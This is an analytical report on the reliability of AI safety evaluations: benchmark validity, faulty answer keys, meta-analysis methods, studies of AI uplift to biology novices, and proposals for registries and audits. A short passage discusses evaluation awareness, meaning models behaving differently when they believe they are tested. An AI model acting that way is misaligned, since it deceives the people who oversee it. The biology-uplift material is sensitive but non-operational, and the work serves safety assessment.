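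Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Developers used both to measure alignment with human preferences. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two tests were about as closely related to general capability as capability tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would follow capability.

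A test that ranks models almost exactly as capability benchmarks do adds little to a record that already includes those benchmarks, and it can't show that a developer's safety work made any difference. This correlation does not prove that the test is invalid, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes.

The models in that study are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found similar problems with a wider set of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each claimed to measure. Benchmarks in the same group should have ranked the models similarly if the labels were right, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with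 the same label.

One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to their results on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test for which developers report results on recent commercial models. If a new model scores higher, readers may conclude that it is less biased when it is only better at reading comprehension.

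The scoring method also affects which benchmarks agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not separate this effect from differences in content, but Desai and colleagues tested it directly on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing an answer format predicted closer agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by an AI judge and all others, sharing a subject no longer predicted closer agreement. Ten refusal tests graded by AI judges may therefore agree partly because of how they are graded.

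This pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues accept that words like "bias" and "refusal" may each cover several different qualities, so the pattern does not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a reviewer who pools tests because they share a label will often combine results that measure different things.

Test designers could prevent some of this confusion by explaining what they mean to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that:

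- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% gave evidence or an argument that the test measured it;
- 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test when comparing models;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

About two fifths of the benchmarks in the review reused existing data, although the paper gives slightly different figures in different places. Reuse can introduce faults that the original test did not have. For example, a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. The review mostly leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, so it does not show whether the tests in system cards are better or worse.

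### Errors in the answer key

A well-designed test can still mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench gives a model a reported bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to write a fix. Automated checks that the model never sees decide whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some checks were so specific that they rejected correct fixes, and that some bug reports were too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 problems, three per problem, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

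In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that improved set. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the full set, and all of them had passed the earlier review. A model that fixed every bug correctly, but in its own way, might score only about 84%.

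The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes the faulty checks more harmful. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a check that unfairly rejects every other solution, so a higher score can reflect memory rather than skill. The faulty checks mattered less when models failed most of the problems. As scores rose, faulty problems made up a growing share of the failures, and small differences between leading models became hard to interpret. Some checks may also wrongly accept bad fixes, but an audit of problems that a model failed will find few of them.

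OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that one too in July 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Pooling scores could not have revealed these faults, which people had to find by rereading the problems, because every model was scored against the same answer key.

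### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges how much safety results depend on test design. When the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model did better on tests that people designed. Even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change the result. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends that measurement specialists work with experts on the harm being tested. The specialists can decide how to sample and score answers, while the harm experts can say which risks are realistic and what a good answer looks like.

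Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person who needed support. Testers should measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer may help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out operational details an attacker could use.

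The company wants more tests that cover whole conversations, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. According to Ryan, it gives the example of a model that handles the first message well but responds badly by the fifth. If nearly every study uses single prompts, as Ford and colleagues' comparison of two generations did, the whole record may miss this danger.

Other recommendations would help reviewers as well as test designers. Reviewers can weight results properly if testers report their uncertainty, and others can attempt a real replication if testers document their settings. Anthropic also wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, which would reduce the chance that dozens of tests repeat one grader's mistakes.

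Safety precautions can limit what testers learn. After its models caused incidents during testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models access to the internet. That seems prudent, but reviewers should not assume that a model would behave as well online as it did offline.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

Critics of pooling argue that combining weak studies produces a precise wrong answer. In a famous medical example, seven small trials had by 1991 tested intravenous magnesium in a total of 1,301 people with suspected heart attacks. The combined odds ratio for death was 0.44 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.71), so magnesium seemed to cut the odds of dying by more than half. LIMIT-2, a British trial of 2,316 patients, then found death rates of 7.8% with magnesium and 10.3% without it.

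ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients published in 1995, contradicted these results. Within five weeks, 7.64% of patients given magnesium had died, compared with 7.24% of the others. Some researchers replied that magnesium works only if doctors give it early, before they restore blood flow to the heart. The MAGIC trial, published in 2002, tested early treatment in 6,213 high-risk patients and found death rates of 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% with placebo.

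This case prompted Egger and Davey Smith to write about misleading meta-analysis. It is awkward for supporters of cumulative review because the statistics showed so little sign of a problem. The magnesium result had a confidence interval further from 1, so it looked even stronger than the 1973 result for streptokinase, which does save lives. But it rested on only 78 deaths, and a few small unpublished trials that found no benefit could have changed it considerably if they had been included.

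Adding the large trial to the pool does not necessarily correct the error. Suppose a reviewer treats the seven small trials as one study and combines them with LIMIT-2 and ISIS-4. If the reviewer assumes all three studies measured the same effect, ISIS-4 gets most of the weight and the odds ratio is about 1.03. If the reviewer allows the true effect to vary between studies, which their disagreement suggests, the usual formula makes the weights more equal. ISIS-4 has 94% of the patients but gets only about 39% of the weight, and the combined odds ratio falls to about 0.74. The interval of 0.47 to 1.16 no longer shows a clear benefit, but a method meant to be cautious has moved the estimate back towards the least reliable trials.

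### Grading studies before combining them

Supporters of pooling reply that reviewers should not trust all studies equally. Medical reviewers assess each trial for bias, meaning features of its design or conduct that could push the result in one direction. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, asks its reviewers to consider how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients received the planned treatment, how much data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they chose the reported result from several.

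An equivalent list for AI tests could cover whether the answer key is correct, whether the model might have seen the questions in training, how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability, whether anyone checked the grader against human experts, and whether the task resembles the danger at issue. Reviewers should ideally assess these points without seeing the results, because they may otherwise look harder for faults in a study whose conclusion they dislike.

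Reviewers can then exclude the weak studies or give them less weight, and check whether the conclusion changes. Suppose four weak studies each find an effect of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, and two sound ones each find 0.1, with a standard error of 0.15. To give the weak studies less weight, reviewers can assume that each might be wrong by a further 0.3 or so because of its design, a figure the table uses as a standard deviation.

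| Treatment of the four weak studies | Combined effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Less weight, with a separate bias in each | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| Less weight, with one bias shared by all four | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| Excluded | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.31 |

The evidence for an effect looks strong if the weak studies get full weight but is unclear without them, so a reviewer should report that the conclusion depends on them. The second and third rows differ only in whether they assume the weak studies are likely to be wrong in the same way. If all four used the same faulty grader, the third row is correct.

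Graders of studies also make mistakes. Bean and colleagues had two experts review each benchmark in a sample of 46, and the experts' average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two teams could therefore grade the same record differently and reach different verdicts. Publishing the grades, with reasons, would at least let readers see where the teams disagreed and recalculate the result.

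### Errors that every test shares

Grading separates better studies from worse ones, so it cannot correct an error they all share. It cannot restore missing studies either, and careful grading of the published magnesium trials might not have made up for the missing ones. If ten tests each have an independent standard error of 3 points but all overstate a model's safety by 5 points, their average will be about 5 points too high, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points around that inflated value. Excluding the worst five tests would widen the margin without reducing the 5-point error.

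Evaluation awareness could be an error of this kind. A reviewer could remove it only with evidence that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. A test that every model recognises may still be useful for comparing models. In the study that found OpenAI's models heeding warnings less often in tests than in real use, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in practice, as OpenAI points out. The scores were too low, but the ranking still helps a reviewer compare a release with a reference model. It is much less helpful for deciding whether the release meets an absolute standard.

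Finding an error that several tests share requires a method that does not share it. That is one reason to combine fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing, as OpenAI does. Under the formula for the effective number of tests, nine tests of one kind, with errors correlated at 0.8, are worth about 1.2 independent tests. If the nine are instead split evenly among three kinds, with a correlation of 0.8 within a kind and 0.2 between kinds, they are worth about 2.4. If one kind of test disagrees sharply with the other two, the reviewer also knows where to start looking for the mistake.

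## A worked case: studies of whether AI helps novices with biology

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both depend on whether a model gives people with little training substantial help with biological weapons. Since 2024, researchers have published at least nine studies of this question that compared people who had a model with people who did not. That is enough to check whether reading the studies together leads to a different verdict than reading them one at a time.

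### The published studies

The four most recent studies all have detailed papers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports Amazon's study, in which people wrote attack plans for experts to grade.

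The entries for RAND (a research institute), OpenAI and Anthropic follow a survey of earlier work in Amazon's paper.

| Study and sponsor | Model | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2024 | Unnamed models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | Internet only | Viability of written attack plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | Answers about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, not significant |
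| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 | 30 people | Three groups | Mixed weapons-related tasks | No significant gain |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Unspecified Claude | 8 people | Control group | Laboratory work | No evidence of a gain |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet only | Written plans for acquiring a weapon | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025 (Los Alamos) | ChatGPT o1 | 10 novices | Internet only | Laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 succeeded, against 1 of 5 |
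| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 (Active Site) | Mid-2025 models from three developers | 153 novices | Internet only | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 (Scale AI, SecureBio) | Mid-2025 models from several developers | 57 novices | Internet only | Eight sets of written and computer tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
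| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 (Amazon) | Unnamed pre-release model | 139 people with some college biology | Internet only | Written attack plans | No gain that met Amazon's criteria |

The table leaves out a 2023 classroom exercise that had no control group and a 2025 Amazon test in which experts scored a model's answers. It also leaves out Anthropic's planning exercise for Mythos 5.1, because every team had the model. Anthropic has also run trials with PhD-level biologists, but those are more relevant to CB-2 than to whether AI helps novices.

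Amazon's survey should be read with care because it credits Zhang and colleagues' study to the wrong authors and gives no intervals for the five earliest studies. Its main text also says that OpenAI and Anthropic used no control groups, although its table describes controlled trials by both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the RAND and OpenAI results much as Amazon's survey does, but a reviewer should not count this as further evidence.

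Only Zhang and colleagues report a statistically significant gain on their main measure. The laboratory trial shows why it would be a mistake to conclude from the number of significant results alone that AI rarely helps novices with biology.

### What the laboratory trial could detect

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and access to an equipped laboratory, but no instructions on how to do the tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter requests. The staff assessing the results did not know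 which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would succeed, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of AI's relative effect is imprecise. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters had in effect predicted a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Three such trials would all miss a real doubling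 about a quarter of the time. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The result is still evidence, and Kaur's approach can estimate its strength. A four-to-five split of successes is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at nearly 30%.

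The trial gives stronger evidence about the absolute gain. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, with an interval of roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. That excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models did not double a small chance of success. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried.

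Other outcomes mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

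That estimate needs caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also covers only one task, and a reviewer can't multiply it to get the effect on finishing all three, because the tasks were not independent. Someone skilled enough to finish one was probably more likely to finish another. If the tasks had been independent and AI had made success on each 1.42 times as likely, it would have made finishing all three about 2.9 times as likely, which is slightly above the interval for the main outcome.

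The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even the word "uplift" can bias a study, because it implies that AI helps. In this trial, models often gave wrong information during the DNA assembly task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

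The trial may understate or overstate the danger. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better and would not have to stop after eight weeks. But participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

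### Which results can be combined

The two laboratory studies with published success rates are the most natural candidates for pooling. Both compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet, and both counted how many completed a practical task. The standard formula for weighting studies by their precision gives these results, using the first attempt at Los Alamos and the main outcome of the larger trial:

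| Studies included | Odds ratio for success with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues alone | 0.78 | 0.20 to 3.0 |
| Both, assuming one true effect | 1.14 | 0.34 to 3.9 |
| Both, allowing the effect to vary | 1.46 | 0.23 to 9.3 |

Adding ten people to a trial of 153 moves the estimate from slight harm to slight benefit. This shows how little information nine successes provide and how sensitive the answer is to the choice of method.

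The pilot was also less rigorous. Experts helped participants who got stuck, and the paper's figures for the second attempt conflict. It reports that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three of five. Even on the first attempt, chance alone would produce a difference in AI's favour at least as large as the one observed about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should focus on describing how AI helps instead of seeking statistical significance. Such descriptions help show where novices fail, but a later reviewer can pool small studies only if they also count the same outcomes in the same way. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory study can't be pooled because the survey gives no success rates for it.

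The studies of written plans are harder to combine. RAND's experts judged whether a plan was viable, OpenAI's graders scored answers, and Amazon's experts rated accuracy, completeness and the likelihood of success at each stage. A reviewer could convert these to a common scale using the average and spread of each group's scores. But the models range from those of summer 2023 to a pre-release model in a 2026 paper, so asking whether the effect has grown would be more useful than combining the results. That question is difficult to answer because the tasks and participants changed along with the models. For example, half of OpenAI's participants were experts, while Amazon excluded anyone with a completed biology degree.

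Nor should a reviewer average written results with laboratory results. Comparing them is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' novices used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and on a difficult virology test their average score rose from 5% without AI to 28% with it. Experts scored 22%. Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (Zhang and colleagues describe the odds ratio of 4.16 as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

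Mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to questions about laboratory work but had no clear effect on whether novices could complete it. Both studies used similar models, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference. The kind of task is a better explanation, though the participants and conditions also differed. This contrast is probably the most useful thing a reviewer learns from reading the studies together, and neither study could have shown it alone.

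Zhang and colleagues' result has weaknesses too. Ten of the 57 participants, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered many questions each and alternated between working with and without AI, instead of being assigned at random. The other 47 typically did one computing task each. AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than novices did with their help, so people who knew how to use them well might have gained more.

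### Indirect evidence and missing methods

Most of the published evidence about a particular release comes from benchmarks. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests. Multiple-choice and similar automated questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found that models had quickly approached the top scores on most public biology benchmarks. They argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real work.

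The laboratory trial supports that reading, since novices also have to ask the model for what it knows, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work. A reviewer should therefore treat high virology scores as a reason to run an uplift study, not as a substitute for one.

Some of the uplift studies are also hard to interpret because the developer has published too little about them. In Anthropic's trial of written plans for Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and those who had the model scored 2.53 times as high, which implies about 63%. Anthropic said that a ratio of 5 would indicate significant additional risk, but Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores or the marking scheme, so readers can tell that Opus 4 did better than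 Sonnet 4 but not what either score means.

Other developers have published even less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight companies' safety tests in late 2025. Meta said that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks, but disclosed no methods. The institute found no reported biological tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Almost all the uplift studies that name their models used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so these gaps limit what anyone can conclude about whole groups of models.

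Amazon published more of its method, including a numerical rule for deciding whether a model helps. Forty-five people planned an attack without the model, then revised their plans with it the next day. Another 45 never had the model, and 49 had it from the start. The expert graders did not know who had used it. Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

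This rule has two problems. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Requiring statistical significance twice makes the model look less helpful than it was. The fewer people a developer recruits, the less likely a real gain is to reach significance, so a small study is easier to pass than a large one. Gupta and colleagues found no material gain in biology, but readers would need an interval for each measure to know how large a gain the study could have missed.

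### What the thresholds require

According to Ho and Berg, the main developers set broadly similar thresholds in 2025. Anthropic's CBRN-3, OpenAI's High and the first level in Google DeepMind's policy all described meaningful help for people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Anthropic's CBRN-4 and OpenAI's Critical described help for experts or well-resourced groups. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2026 with CB-1 and CB-2.

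Developers reached different verdicts on models of the same generation. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, while Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not even reached the early-warning level for its own threshold. The studies can't show which developer was right, because participants in the laboratory trial and in Zhang and colleagues' study could switch between companies' models, and Amazon's study covered only one unnamed model.

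The thresholds are also too vague to compare directly with the results. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 6.6% to 17%, the top of the range in the laboratory trial. OpenAI might well call that meaningful help. Amazon's policy, which Gupta and colleagues quote, refers to enabling someone to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A 17% chance of completing part of the work is hardly reliable, so the same result could put a model above one company's threshold and below another's.

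The right control group also depends on the developer's baseline. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, which a control group with the internet but no AI roughly matches. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's baseline includes existing AI models. Testing a new model against that baseline would require a control group that already used an older model, and neither the laboratory trial nor Zhang and colleagues' study had such a group.

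### The same evidence under each view

If each release should be judged on its own tests, none of the nine studies counts for or against a model released in late 2026 that is more capable than those of mid-2025. Its developer would have to run its own study with novices or admit that it does not know how much the model helps them. A laboratory trial would be hard to fit into the release schedule. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while that trial was running. Without a new trial, the verdict under this view is "unknown", and a cautious developer would keep its safeguards.

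Comparing the new model with an earlier one gives a firmer answer about which safeguards it needs, but not about how much uplift it provides. The new model is much more capable than GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their fairly reassuring results can't be assumed to apply to it. The laboratory result for mid-2025 models can't be assumed to apply either. In June 2025 the best score on SecureBio's virology test was about 44%, by OpenAI's o3. Mythos 5.1 later scored 58% on what appears to be the same test, though perhaps with a different harness. The new model would need a full assessment, and until then the developer should keep at least the safeguards it applied to the weaker model.

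A cumulative review would conclude that by mid-2025 AI gave novices substantial help with written biology problems. Its effect on laboratory work was probably small in absolute terms, but the evidence could not rule out that AI doubled a low success rate. For attack plans, the early studies and Amazon's found no clear gain, while Anthropic's small trial of Opus 4 suggested one. Every laboratory study in the table that named its models used ones from 2025 or earlier, so the review would have to extrapolate to the new model. It could not rule out that the new model had crossed the lower threshold, and it too would recommend keeping the safeguards.

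The full record therefore does not change the practical verdict on the new release. It does make the verdict on mid-2025 models more precise, because it shows that their high benchmark scores overstated how much they helped novices in a laboratory. A reader needs both results to judge the risk, since the benchmarks alone would make it look too high and the finding of "no significant difference" alone would make it look too low. Righetti reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

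For 2026 models, the record mainly shows what hasn't been measured. With only one informative laboratory trial, assessors can't tell how much the effect changes from one generation of models to the next, so they don't know how far to discount the result. A second trial with the same tasks and newer models would test those models and give assessors their first measurement of the change. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and he thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money. He adds that relying on later trials makes sense only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

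## What a cumulative review would require

The biology studies were hard to combine because nobody had planned to combine them. Researchers measured different outcomes and reported different details, so a reviewer has to decide which studies belong together after seeing the results. In a cumulative review, reviewers would make most of those decisions beforehand. Medical reviewers follow an established sequence of steps for this. Parts of nearly every step now exist for AI, but nobody seems to have joined them into one procedure.

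### Fixing the question and the decision rule

Reviewers have to start with a question that evidence could answer. It should specify the people, the task, the comparison and the size of effect that matters, which "Is this model dangerous in biology?" does not. For example, reviewers might ask whether the best models on sale raise the share of novices who complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks by at least 5 percentage points, compared with the internet alone.

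A decision rule then specifies an action for each possible answer. Suppose a developer promises to keep its strongest safeguards unless the top of the 95% interval is below 5 points. The interval in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, so the safeguards would stay. With a limit of 10 points, the same trial would let the developer relax them. Anyone who sets the limit after seeing the result can therefore choose whether the safeguards stay.

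This kind of rule also stops a developer from passing by running a tiny study, because a small study has a wide interval. If the models made no difference and 6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. Amazon's rule instead makes it easier to pass with a small study.

Developers' safety policies are rarely this specific. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares them with international risk management standards and finds that the policies often do not state explicitly how they define risk or why they set their thresholds where they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that the newer policies still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who decides.

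Anthropic has a more definite threshold for automated AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. For the second condition, it compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Nobody could make that comparison using one release's tests alone, so Anthropic's definition already requires part of the record.

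### Registering tests in advance

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggests a similar registry for AI safety research. Researchers would submit their plans, and a linked journal would agree to publish the results whatever they were. Other people could then avoid repeating failed work, and automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small negative results to forecast how an AI system will behave.

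The post's author ends up doubtful. Checking submissions would take time from the few people able to do it, and without checks a negative result might only mean that someone did the experiment badly. Private work would stay out of the registry. Writing up failures might also not be worth the effort, so the author suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for researchers who write them up.

These objections are weaker for the tests that developers run before a release. A few companies run most of them, they reuse many of the same tests, and their staff have to plan the work anyway. A half-page entry could give the model, the question, the tests, the number of setups and the date. Even if the developer later published nothing, readers would know about the tests.

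A developer that cannot reveal a plan could publish a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the plan's text. Changing even one word would change the code, so when the developer later shows the plan to a regulator, the regulator can compute the code again and confirm that the plan is the original. The registry would also have to show how many codes each developer had filed. Otherwise a developer could register ten plans and produce only the convenient one.

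No law or code described so far requires developers to register each test publicly before running it. California's SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and the EU Code requires reports to the AI Office.

### Recording every run

Registered tests are not much use later if every tester stores results differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for AI test results and a public repository that uses it. Each record identifies the model, how the tester accessed it, the settings and what the scores mean, and can also include the answers to individual questions. Contributors state whether they, the developer or a third party ran the test. Software automatically converts results from three widely used test harnesses into the shared format.

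The repository keeps conflicting results instead of choosing between them. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge benchmark because testers used different harnesses. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so contributors have to fix mistakes with a visible correction or retraction. Cumulative review needs this history because someone who reopens a verdict has to know what the evidence looked like when the assessor reached it.

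Storing individual answers can also show why two runs disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared each score with the official one. On one benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched, as they would expect from random variation in the models' answers. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. On a third, one model's official answers were blank, so they had scored zero. A reviewer who saw only the averages could not have told these causes apart.

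Adding or subtracting a fixed amount may not correct for differences between harnesses. In the repository's results on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark, switching from one harness to another substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another.

By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. But a shared format cannot restore details that testers never recorded. Contributors drew the results from 31 formats, and on average across these, only 23% of entries gave the temperature setting. In 98% of all entries, the service or software used to run the model was unknown.

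OpenEval, a similar project, organises its data by question. Its website lists more than 225,000 questions from 64 benchmarks, with over 8 million responses, or about 36 per question. Reviewers can search records like these for questions that appear in two supposedly separate tests, or for questions that every strong model gets "wrong", which may mean the listed answer is faulty. But an open repository could not include questions that would help someone make a weapon.

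Both projects are most useful for benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly supports human preference votes and tests with several agents. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies would need more fields, and the STREAM criteria are a good starting point for these. A larger gap is that contributing is voluntary, so the repositories can do little about results that developers prefer to keep private.

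### Searching for evidence and grading it

Reviewers of AI evaluations would have to search well beyond academic databases, because results often appear in system cards, blog posts and government reports. They should record where and when they searched, and what they searched for, so that someone else can repeat the search.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of the AI Security Institute's own tests, reports that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for a different set of written and computer tasks, and it strengthens the conclusion that AI helps novices with such tasks. A reviewer who searched only for papers about novices could easily miss this result.

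Measure 3.1 of the EU Code comes closest to a duty to search. Signatories must gather information about each systemic risk from sources other than the model under assessment. The listed methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and market analyses, which may cover what other companies' models can do. However, signatories choose among these methods and decide how thorough to be in light of the risk, so one that read 200 papers and one that ran a few web searches might both claim to have complied.

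Finding unpublished results requires access to developers' internal material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of outside auditors who would check developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some developers already allow a version of this. Anthropic, for example, gave METR non-public material so that METR could review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response.

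That review covered one company's argument about its own models. A cumulative review of a risk would require the same kind of access at several developers, so that reviewers could compare the developers' unpublished results. The AI Office, which receives reports from every signatory of the EU Code, may be the only body with a standing right to do this.

Reviewers then have to grade what they find, so they need to know how each test came about. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report should cover six things: who the testers were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

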